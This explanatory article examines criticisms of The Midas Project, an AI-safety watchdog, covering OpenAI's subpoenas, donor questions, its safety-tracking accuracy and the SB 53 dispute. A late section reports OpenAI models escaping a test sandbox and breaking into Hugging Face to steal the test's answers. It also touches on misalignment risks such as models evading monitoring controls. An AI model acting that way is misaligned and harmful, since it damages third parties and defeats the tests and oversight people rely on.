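# Criticisms of The Midas Project and Tyler Johnston's responses

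## What is The Midas Project, and what do its critics object to?

The Midas Project is a small American nonprofit that checks whether AI companies keep their safety promises and campaigns publicly against those it believes do not. Tyler Johnston founded it in early 2024 and directs it. The name refers to the mythical king whose touch turned everything to gold, including his food. The group borrowed the comparison from AI researchers such as Stuart Russell, who use it to describe powerful machines with badly chosen goals. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the subject of the group's best-known work and its most powerful critic.

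### Origins and size

Johnston, who has a bachelor's degree from Harvard, came to AI from animal advocacy. He had worked at The Humane League, which presses food companies over their treatment of farm animals, and at the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. In *Announcing The Midas Project*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 13 June 2024, Johnston (2024) proposed applying the animal groups' method to AI. They ran corporate campaigns, which put public pressure on one named company to make a specific change. Groups such as The Humane League had threatened to expose food companies that fell short of their customers' expectations, and nearly all of the US companies promised to stop using eggs from caged hens.

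The case for doing the same with AI ran roughly as follows. AI companies are in a race that pushes even the cautious ones to cut corners. Consumers broadly want the industry to slow down, but they have no easy way to express that when they pick a product. Regulation is the usual remedy for a market failure of this kind, and the one Johnston found most promising, but he thought it was coming too slowly, and nobody knew yet which rules would work best. That left voluntary measures, which companies would need some reason to adopt. Existing activists, in his telling, either wrote off such measures as public relations or demanded a worldwide halt to AI development. (Johnston had a foot in the second camp himself: a footnote disclosed that he was a volunteer and board member for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt.)

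Another footnote included the caveat that nobody yet knew how far the food companies would honour their promises. This caveat matters because, although the group's first campaign was to get Cognition, a coding startup, to publish a safety policy, much of its later work has been about whether companies follow the policies they already have.

The Midas Project reported in a 2024 funding application that it had started that summer with less than $25,000 and help from volunteers, that Johnston was its only full-time employee, and that the US tax authorities had just approved it as a charity. Johnston mainly wanted money to hire a second full-time employee, and found it "a bit challenging" to be a solo founder. A year later, in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an article for The Verge, Field (2025) still called him the group's "sole employee" when describing the subpoena, a legal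 demand for documents, that OpenAI served on him in August 2025.

In the autumn of 2025, The Midas Project advertised for a Program Manager, describing itself as "a watchdog organization in growth mode". The same hiring round, with a deadline of 15 November, sought a Communications Lead, a Research Specialist and a part-time Video & Multimedia Producer. The three salaried posts each offered at least $80,000 a year, more than three times the money the whole organisation had started with. The group had one full-time employee up to the summer of 2025 and has probably had several since, though its home page gives no staff number and describes most participants in its campaigns as unpaid volunteers.

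### What it produces

Apart from campaigns, the group's output consists mostly of documents and databases:

- Watchtower, a public log of changes to AI companies' policies and commitments.
- The Seoul Tracker, a report card on an international safety promise that sixteen companies made in 2024.
- *The OpenAI Files*, a long dossier on OpenAI's governance and leadership.
- Model Republic, a newsletter that investigates the AI industry and its political spending.

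The newsletter is the most recent of these and the closest to ordinary journalism. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, published in April 2026, began with an email that a supposed reporter had sent to Encode, an AI policy nonprofit. Johnston could find no trace of the reporter. He then ran all 94 articles on the reporter's site, Acutus, through an AI-text detector, which marked 69% as wholly AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. The site's public code contained a button for generating a draft story. Johnston also found links to a consulting firm that he places at the centre of OpenAI's political operation. The evidence that software writes the site is strong because it comes from the site's own code as well as a detector. The connection to OpenAI's money is more tentative. OpenAI's political fund only "appears to be" paying for the site, according to the headline.

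### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Most of the promises the group tracks are in safety frameworks, documents in which AI companies say which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply. Some companies call theirs a responsible scaling policy or a preparedness framework.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, gives an idea of how they work. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, it commits OpenAI to assess every new model in four categories:

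- cyber offense
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control, meaning AI systems that slip out of human hands

The company is supposed to assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own precautions.

The company writes these rules for itself, and until recently it could ignore them without legal penalty. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not specify what the framework must contain. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Johnston told Fortune.

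Companies can revise commitments they make voluntarily. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on a review by a panel for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The institute is itself a critic of the AI race, but anyone who has kept the old versions of the documents can check such a claim, which is the purpose of a log like Watchtower.

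The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies from across the industry promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, explaining how they would evaluate the risks of their most advanced models and setting "red lines" that the models should not cross. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the text as a private-sector proposal that no government has enacted. Nobody could fine a signatory for missing the deadline. About the only penalty available was public embarrassment, which The Midas Project tried to impose with its Seoul Tracker.

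The Midas Project concluded in its Tracker that companies had fallen short overall. In its announcement, which Journal of Cyber Policy carried as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group also credited many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own.

### Why OpenAI's restructuring drew opposition

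OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. It later added a business arm to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control, and OpenAI limited what investors could earn. *The OpenAI Files* (2025) put the original limit at 100 times the money invested. Any profit beyond that was to go to humanity. If OpenAI built a machine that could do nearly all human work, those profits might be enormous.

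By 2024 the company wanted to loosen this arrangement. Its first plan would have turned the business into a for-profit company independent of the nonprofit. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 and proposed instead to make the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI presented this as keeping the nonprofit in charge.

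Many nonprofits were unconvinced, more because of charity law than AI. A charity's assets exist for the public's benefit, and its managers may not simply give them to investors. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a charitable funder, told Field that OpenAI's charitable assets "are owned by the public". Her foundation wanted California's attorney general to protect them, and asked how much of the new company the nonprofit would own and who would govern it. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* argued that under the revised plan the nonprofit's board could still fire the company's directors but would lose direct ownership and day-to-day control. The legal duty might then shift from putting the mission first to balancing it against profit.

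OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board and received a stake of about 26%. Its mission takes precedence over profit on safety and security. These terms give the nonprofit much more than the first plan did. Critics still doubt that the foundation really controls the company. A year after the restructuring, *OpenAI Report Card* found that only two of the foundation's 11 board members did not also sit on the company's board.

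### The OpenAI Files and the open letter

The Midas Project made its two main contributions to this fight in 2025, before the outcome was settled. On 18 June, it released *The OpenAI Files* with the Tech Oversight Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against large technology companies. Field reports in *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* that Johnston had spent about a year collecting public information on OpenAI and a month turning it into a dossier. The dossier fills more than 50 pages under four headings: the restructuring, chief executive Sam Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest.

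The joint press release, The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), cited more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. The two groups alleged that OpenAI had backed restrictive non-disclosure agreements with threats to take away equity that staff had already earned, broken safety commitments and habitually put product launches first. They also alleged that several board members who would decide on the restructuring had significant potential conflicts of interest. They wanted OpenAI to keep its profit caps, put the mission first and accept stronger oversight.

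Johnston's statement in the release described OpenAI's duty to humanity as "a legal obligation to every reader of this report". That is a stretch, because in the United States a state's attorney general generally enforces a charity's duties, and an ordinary member of the public usually has no standing to sue. Sacha Haworth, who runs Johnston's partner organization, the Tech Oversight Project, went further and accused Altman of having "repeatedly lied to board members".

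Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, observed in Fortune that the media had already reported much of the information over the years. Altman's troubles with the board, for example, were public knowledge after it removed him in November 2023 and he returned following a chaotic week. The report's reliability therefore depends mostly on the reporting it draws on, though the compilers are responsible for the selection and framing. They also drew on confidential conversations with former employees, which became important once OpenAI's lawyers asked for the group's papers. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

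The open letter was milder, more a request for disclosure than an accusation. The Midas Project and other groups organised it to ask OpenAI seven questions about the coming restructuring. More than 10,000 people signed, including Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees. Private requests had achieved little. Bell recalled that her foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier to ask about the conversion and got no answers.

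### The objections

OpenAI's executives question who is behind the group. The company's subpoenas suggested that The Midas Project was acting for Elon Musk, a co-founder turned rival who was suing to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that nonprofits opposing the plan could in theory have Musk's backing.

Companies also dispute the group's findings. In September 2026, it alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by releasing models without the risk tiers OpenAI had promised in its own framework. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance.

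The remaining objection is that confrontation may be misdirected or do harm, and it comes from people who share the group's aims. Commenters on The Midas Project's launch post doubted that Cognition was the right target and that tactics from campaigns about eggs would work on AI companies. Johnston himself acknowledged in the 2024 funding application that his campaigns risked polarising the companies' staff and putting them off safety altogether.

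## Is The Midas Project secretly funded by OpenAI's rivals?

Nobody has produced evidence that Elon Musk funds or directs The Midas Project. OpenAI suggested that he might, first in subpoenas and then on social media, during the fight over its restructuring. The public grounds for the suspicion were that the group was new and agreed with Musk about the restructuring. The group does have a documented backer with money in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals, but the sum is small.

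### The subpoenas

On the evening of 19 August 2025, while Johnston was travelling in California, his roommate texted him that a man was knocking at their door in Oklahoma with legal papers. According to Field, OpenAI had hired an Oklahoma firm called Smoking Gun Investigations to deliver two subpoenas, which both eventually reached him by email. One was for Johnston personally and the other for The Midas Project, and each was 15 pages long.

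The subpoenas were part of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and his deputy of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. OpenAI filed counterclaims alleging that Musk was harassing it, which gave its lawyers a reason to look for people he might be paying.

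OpenAI's Jason Kwon later published Johnston's subpoena himself. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, summarised what OpenAI wanted:

- anything showing a relationship with Musk or with Meta, whose chief executive Musk had reportedly tried to recruit for a takeover bid in February 2025
- all of the group's funding sources (with dates and amounts, Field adds)
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure, or any change to it that anyone had made or contemplated
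- documents about potential investments in OpenAI by for-profit companies

The demand for governance documents caused most of the alarm. Johnston said it amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. His description seems fair. OpenAI had not explicitly asked for such a list, but the group had spent much of the year working on the restructuring, so full compliance would have meant handing over most of its correspondence. That included confidential conversations behind The OpenAI Files and private information about people who had signed the open letter.

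Field reported that by October 2025 at least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas, including The Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, Encode and the Future of Life Institute.

### OpenAI's reasons

The San Francisco Standard reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. The dispute drew much wider attention on 10 October, when Calvin posted his account. Johnston then posted his. Goldman (2025) reported both accounts and Kwon's reply in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.

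Kwon began with Encode, which had filed an amicus brief (an outsider's arguments to the court) supporting part of Musk's case. He found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk, and he said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. This explanation did not cover The Midas Project, which had filed nothing. But Kwon also wrote that after Musk sued, several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether anyone was coordinating them.

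He also defended the sweeping language, saying that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents, then the other side objects or refuses and the two negotiate what to hand over. He added that Johnston's subpoena, unlike Encode's, did not mention SB 53, which Encode had worked on.

Some of this is right. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and now opposes the restructuring, accepted that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to relevant information from outsiders if its requests were narrow and well founded. A secret payment from Musk to a group publishing dossiers on OpenAI would presumably have been relevant. Something like the negotiation Kwon described also happened. Johnston found a lawyer, learned that he did not have to produce everything, and as of October 2025 had avoided doing so.

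The grounds for suspecting Musk look much weaker. Page pointed out that The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had all received subpoenas although none of them had filed an amicus brief. What they shared with Encode was campaigning against the restructuring. All of them had also publicly criticised Musk. Page is hardly neutral, since he had worked with several of these groups on another open letter, but his objection does not depend on his motives.

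Opposing the restructuring is also poor evidence of taking Musk's money, because many people opposed it for their own reasons. Delaware's attorney general filed an amicus brief in the same case, and the AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell called scepticism about the change the majority position in the AI safety community.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that he found it "really hard" to see how the funding question was relevant to the lawsuit. He was more worried that a small group would have to pay lawyers to search its records or fight the subpoena, and said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to cover the legal bill. The court had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's takeover efforts and his past plans for the company, but in August 2025 a judge said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to "drive through this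 opening". As Field reports it, the remark was about OpenAI's evidence-gathering in general, not a ruling that Johnston's subpoena was improper.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, objected in a personal capacity, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He took the worry about Musk seriously, describing him as "certainly out to get us", but said OpenAI had plenty of public material to fight Musk with and did not need to go after small organisations.

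### Johnston's answer

Johnston denies taking money from Musk or having any contact with him, and he has noted that The Midas Project criticises xAI, Musk's AI company. He said neither he nor the group had any part in the lawsuit. He also said that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have given it "a simple 'man I wish'" and moved on.

The San Francisco Foundation's experience suggests that a plain denial would not have satisfied OpenAI. The foundation's representatives told OpenAI in a meeting that they had no financial or other relationship with Musk, but OpenAI subpoenaed the foundation months later. If OpenAI suspected a secret arrangement, it had little reason to trust a denial. That is a reason to ask about Musk under oath, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed everything the group had ever written about the company's governance.

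The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes two guesses by Johnston about the subpoenas' real purpose. He said maybe OpenAI wanted to know whom it needed to buy off, or maybe it wanted to bury its critics in paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided on the restructuring. There is no direct evidence for either guess. The timing has a more ordinary explanation, since discovery in the Musk case had closed by 10 October and any lawyer who wanted documents from outsiders had to ask before then.

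The journalist Timothy Lee had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving like this, but he thought it plausible that OpenAI had instead hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon could have blamed the lawyers, but he called the subpoena to Encode "a routine step in litigation," which makes it harder to treat the affair as an accident.

Johnston says the subpoenas did lasting damage. He tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field, and he called this another way of constraining speech. He is the only source for this and did not name the insurers, but his account is easy to believe because an insurer has little reason to cover a group that the world's most valuable private company has just subpoenaed.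 In a later interview reported by Futurism, he said it was "a bit scary" that such a company had his address.

### Was the group "suddenly newly formed"?

Kwon's phrase implies that The Midas Project sprang up in response to Musk's lawsuit. The dates provide only a partial check on this. On 6 March 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Musk had filed his first suit the week before. He later dropped it, and SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) notes that he sued again in federal court a few months after the first attempt. Johnston says he founded the group about 19 months before the October 2025 row, which would be around March 2024.

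| When | Musk and OpenAI | The Midas Project |
|---|---|---|
| Around March 2024 | Musk files his first suit | Johnston founds the group |
| June 2024 | Musk withdraws the suit | Johnston announces the group; its first campaign targets Cognition |
| August 2024 | Musk sues again in federal court | |
| By late 2024 | The second suit continues | The group co-leads a petition against OpenAI |
| June 2025 | | The group co-publishes The OpenAI Files |
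| August 2025 | OpenAI subpoenas its critics | The group receives two subpoenas |

Kwon was right that the group was young, and it was founded very close to the time of Musk's first suit. Someone determined to see a connection could also point to the petition. According to The Midas Project's funding application, the petition concerned OpenAI's "slow abandonment" of its original safety and nonprofit mission, which was also Musk's complaint.

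The Midas Project would have been a strange front for Musk. Its first target, Cognition, had nothing to do with his lawsuit against OpenAI, and its methods came from animal advocacy. Musk was dropping his case when Johnston introduced the group to the public. The group was about a year and a half old by the time OpenAI sent the subpoenas, so it is a stretch to say it formed "suddenly".

The timing doesn't rule out that Musk or someone else began funding the group in 2025, when its work on OpenAI became prominent. Only financial records could show whether that happened.

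### Where the money comes from

Johnston's favourite evidence is the group's Form 990, the annual return that American charities must make public. He told Field, "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," and said OpenAI could have looked up the form and seen that the group took in less than $75,000 in 2024.

His earlier statements fit this figure. In the late-2024 funding application, when he had no reason to think about subpoenas, he reported about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year. Most of the money so far had come from individual donors. Some institutions had told him they found such adversarial work hard to support.

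The Midas Project's 2024 tax filing is weaker evidence than it seems. The public version of a charity's return normally leaves out donors' names, so it shows how much money came in but very little about where it came from. The filing also predates the group's best-known work on OpenAI, which it did in 2025. The three salaried posts it advertised that autumn would alone cost at least $240,000 a year, over three times its entire income for 2024. Somebody must be paying for this growth. Publicity from the subpoenas may have brought in donations, though that is a guess.

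The only institutional grant on record with a named source came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which collects applications and recommends grants to wealthy donors. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $31,000 for The Midas Project's general support, out of almost $20 million in the round, and gives the source as Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor and philanthropist. Encode received $50,000 and LASST $278,000 in the same round, so at least three of the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed had a backer in common. Mowshowitz, who fiercely criticised the subpoenas, was one of the round's assessors, but his track recommended nothing for The Midas Project. The fund's list of grants for 2026 does not include Johnston's group.

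Tallinn is also an investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors. According to Longterm Wiki, he led its $124 million Series A, an early funding round, and invests in AI companies mainly to have "a voice of concern from the inside."

OpenAI has asked almost exactly this question, which is awkward for The Midas Project. The company's attorney Ann O'Leary told reporters that Encode and similar critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding. The Decoder reported that she wanted to know whether their backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". At least one of The Midas Project's backers has invested in a competitor. No critic appears to have raised this against the group, although the evidence for it is better than the evidence for any claim about Musk.

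The grant is still weak evidence of secret funding. The fund published it, and Johnston mentioned it in his public application. The fund gave the money for general support at the suggestion of independent assessors, and it was too little to pay one employee for half a year at the salaries the group now offers. The group has also criticised Anthropic, which one would not expect if it were working for Anthropic's investors.

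The grant seems to comply with the group's rules on gifts. *The Midas Project*, its profile page on the donation site Every.org, says the group refuses "direct corporate contributions" from companies in the industries it monitors, as well as gifts from those companies' leadership. An outside investor is neither of these. But the group also says it "may" decline any gift that could reasonably compromise its "actual or perceived editorial independence", and a suspicious reader could well think that an Anthropic investor's money affects how independent a critic of OpenAI looks. The simplest remedy would be to extend the policy to large investors or to disclose their investments next to any grant.

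A reader commenting on Johnston's June 2024 launch post asked who was behind the group, and Johnston defended the privacy of its donors and staff. He took this position more than a year before OpenAI subpoenaed him, which makes it hard to dismiss as a litigation tactic.

The case for privacy has become stronger since then. Donors to a group that antagonises powerful companies might reasonably fear attention from those companies' lawyers, and in August 2025 OpenAI demanded the donors' names. But a watchdog that criticises companies for secrecy can expect questions about its own secrecy. Publishing the names of large donors while keeping small ones private would answer most of the reasonable questions, and would harm the group much less than giving OpenAI its files.

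### What the lawsuit turned up

OpenAI seems to have found no link through discovery. This is weaker evidence for Johnston than it would be if OpenAI had received everything it asked him for. Kwon complained in October 2025 that most of the company's questions remained unanswered. But OpenAI could have asked the judge to enforce the subpoenas if it believed the documents would prove its case. Encode refused to hand anything over, and Calvin said that OpenAI never replied.

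OpenAI continued to pursue Musk himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported that in April 2026, weeks before the trial, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate what he called Musk's "improper and anti-competitive behavior".

The trial did not settle who funds OpenAI's critics. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. No evidence connecting Musk to The Midas Project appears to have come out in court.

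OpenAI has since published its own summary of the conflict, *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*. It accuses Musk of running a smear campaign with the help of unnamed "intermediaries" and of coordinating with Mark Zuckerberg, but it does not mention The Midas Project or any other nonprofit critic. If OpenAI had found a payment from Musk to Johnston, it would have had a strong reason to include it.

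## Does its tracking overstate what companies have done?

The Midas Project's tracking mostly matches the companies' own documents, but its most serious accusation, that OpenAI broke California law in February 2026, is unproven. No named critic appears to have argued at length that the group inflates minor edits. Companies have instead responded to particular accusations, so the fairest test is to examine some of those.

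A tracker can make three kinds of claim about a company, and each needs different evidence:

- **The text changed.** A saved copy of the old page settles this.
- **The change weakens a safeguard.** This takes a comparison of what the company had to do before and after, and reasonable people can disagree about the result.
- **The company broke a promise or a law.** This takes evidence of what the company did while the wording was in force and, for a law, eventually a ruling.

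Watchtower is a log of edits, so it is reliable about changes to the text, but readers may assume that an entry means a company broke a promise. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic removed a page about voluntary commitments it had made under the Biden administration, then said that it still stood by them. Anthropic made a more significant edit in May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, when it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect against theft by insiders with access to the systems that run its models. This weakened a safeguard, but it was not a breach, because Anthropic was free to rewrite its own standard before applying it.

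### The Seoul grades

The Seoul Tracker involves much more judgement than Watchtower. It grades each company's safety framework on the quality of its written commitments and, where there is evidence, on whether the company has carried them out. When Johnston launched it in February 2025, he asked readers not to take the grades "too seriously" and called them "one opinionated take". He invited corrections and promised to update the grades as companies published or changed their policies. He thought both compliance and quality were much worse than he had hoped, and that the policies differed mostly in how vague they were.

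The press release about nine days later made a stronger claim. According to the copy in Journal of Cyber Policy, most signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, fell short on every component of the commitments. This doesn't distinguish companies that had published nothing by the deadline, and so had plainly broken their promise, from those that had published something the group considered poor. Companies in the second group had done what they promised, though badly, and could reasonably dispute the verdict.

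Meta belongs in the latter group. It had published a framework by then, which OpenAI later credited with helping to shape the criteria in its own. The Midas Project may still be right that the framework was weak, but "fell short" is an opinion in Meta's case, and the release would have been fairer if it had repeated Johnston's caution.

### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in April 2025. Under the old version, the company tracked four kinds of dangerous ability, measuring them at each major release and preparing safeguards in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rearranged them and added a lower tier of "research categories" for risks the company would study but not fully track.

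| Tracked before April 2025 | In the new version |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Still tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Chemical and biological still tracked; radiological and nuclear moved to research |
| Model autonomy | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to research |
| Persuasion | In neither list |

OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion got the most attention. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI could cite its new rule of tracking a risk only if it met five criteria, including that it be measurable and that its harm be immediate or irreversible. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that other teams and society at large could deal with milder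 forms of persuasion, but not with a model skilled enough to change minds across a whole country. He argued that a preparedness policy should track risks long before they become problems.

So the text changed, and there is a good argument that it weakened a safeguard, but OpenAI broke no promise by changing it. (Manipulation has since come back in another OpenAI document, presumably because European rules cover it.)

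An edit that looks minor when a watchdog logs it can later matter a great deal, as OpenAI's treatment of long-range autonomy shows. OpenAI said it did not yet understand this ability well enough to track it fully. Ten months later, its answer to an accusation that it had broken the law depended on whether a model had that ability, and it had no reliable test for it.

### The SB 53 allegation

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model and the first it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required, in breach of SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the case could become the first test of the law.

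The missing safeguards concern misalignment, meaning a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. They apply when OpenAI uses a model widely on its own systems. They are separate from the protections against criminals misusing a model, which OpenAI described at length in its safety report.

The dispute is about two columns of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. One describes the risks of a model with High cyber ability, including the danger that such a model, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could get around the controls OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it. Long-range autonomy here means being able to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. The next column, which lists the safeguards, requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention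 autonomy.

OpenAI says the condition in the risk column also applies to the safeguards. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous. According to the card, OpenAI had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, so the safeguards were not needed, and that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied with the law.

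This reading has some support. If the risk a safeguard addresses arises only in autonomous models, a model without autonomy does not need that safeguard. OpenAI also labelled the column "guidelines". Another table in the framework calls for a misalignment report when a model has long-range autonomy and a High ability in any tracked category. That requirement would be partly redundant if High cyber ability were enough by itself.

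The Midas Project still has the better reading of the text, because OpenAI wrote "require" and attached no condition. At least one outsider had read it in much the same way long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post about the April 2025 revision, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber ability, though it added "probably", which gives OpenAI's claim of ambiguity a little support. Encode's Nathan Calvin told his followers that the text did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI could have updated its plan before the release.

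Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody has to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test and relied on substitutes, along with the judgement of its internal safety advisers. The evidence in its own report is mixed:

- The US government's AI testing centre saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work.
- OpenAI's simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
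- Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a demanding set of multi-stage attack scenarios.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, particularly since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had the world's best scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI seems to have applied two standards, since it classed the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that ability, but treated a lack of evidence as good enough for autonomy.

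A lot depends on who is right about the wording, because if the requirement applied, OpenAI had probably not met it. OpenAI came close to conceding this. It had spent five months monitoring its internal use of such models, but the monitoring was not designed to stop harm as it happened, and OpenAI wrote that the monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

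Johnston called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". He said a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it. His group added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. This last argument is the strongest part of the group's case, because OpenAI noticed the problem in time to write a note about it in the safety report and so could presumably have amended the framework too.

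The evidence supports saying that OpenAI "may have violated" the law, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI did. A court might accept the company's account of what it meant, especially since OpenAI disclosed the problem itself. Fortune, which also had trouble with this distinction, changed its headline on the day of publication and moved OpenAI's denial higher up to make clear that the company disputed the claim.

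### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, in order to measure their full ability. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

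Johnston returned to the February dispute in comments to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. He said OpenAI had maintained in February that its model lacked long-range autonomy, but the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had it, and he asked "where are the safeguards now". That is a good question about July, but it doesn't show that he was right in February, because the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, both newer than GPT-5.3-Codex.

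Johnston was more careful about another claim. Several experts thought the attack showed that OpenAI's models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level of danger, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had worked out suitable safeguards. He said a plain reading suggested this, but volunteered that the definition requires previously unknown exploits "of all severity levels" and that the ones used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough.

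He was arguably too generous to OpenAI here, because a model can also qualify as Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In any case, someone who always chose the most damaging interpretation would not have raised the doubt. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical, but said it was conducting a review and would publish a technical report.

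### What California has done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is responsible for enforcing SB 53. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating The Midas Project's allegation. A week later Bonta said he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), but the case he was pressing at the time was against Musk's xAI.

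Bonta responded much more strongly to the Hugging Face attack. He announced a formal investigation in August, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that he served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. He sued the company in November, and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accused it of stonewalling the state's investigations.

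The lawsuit does not settle the February dispute. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July attack, and its title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53's narrow scope may explain its absence. KQED notes that companies must report a safety incident to the state only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. There is no public sign that Bonta has acted on the GPT-5.3-Codex claim.

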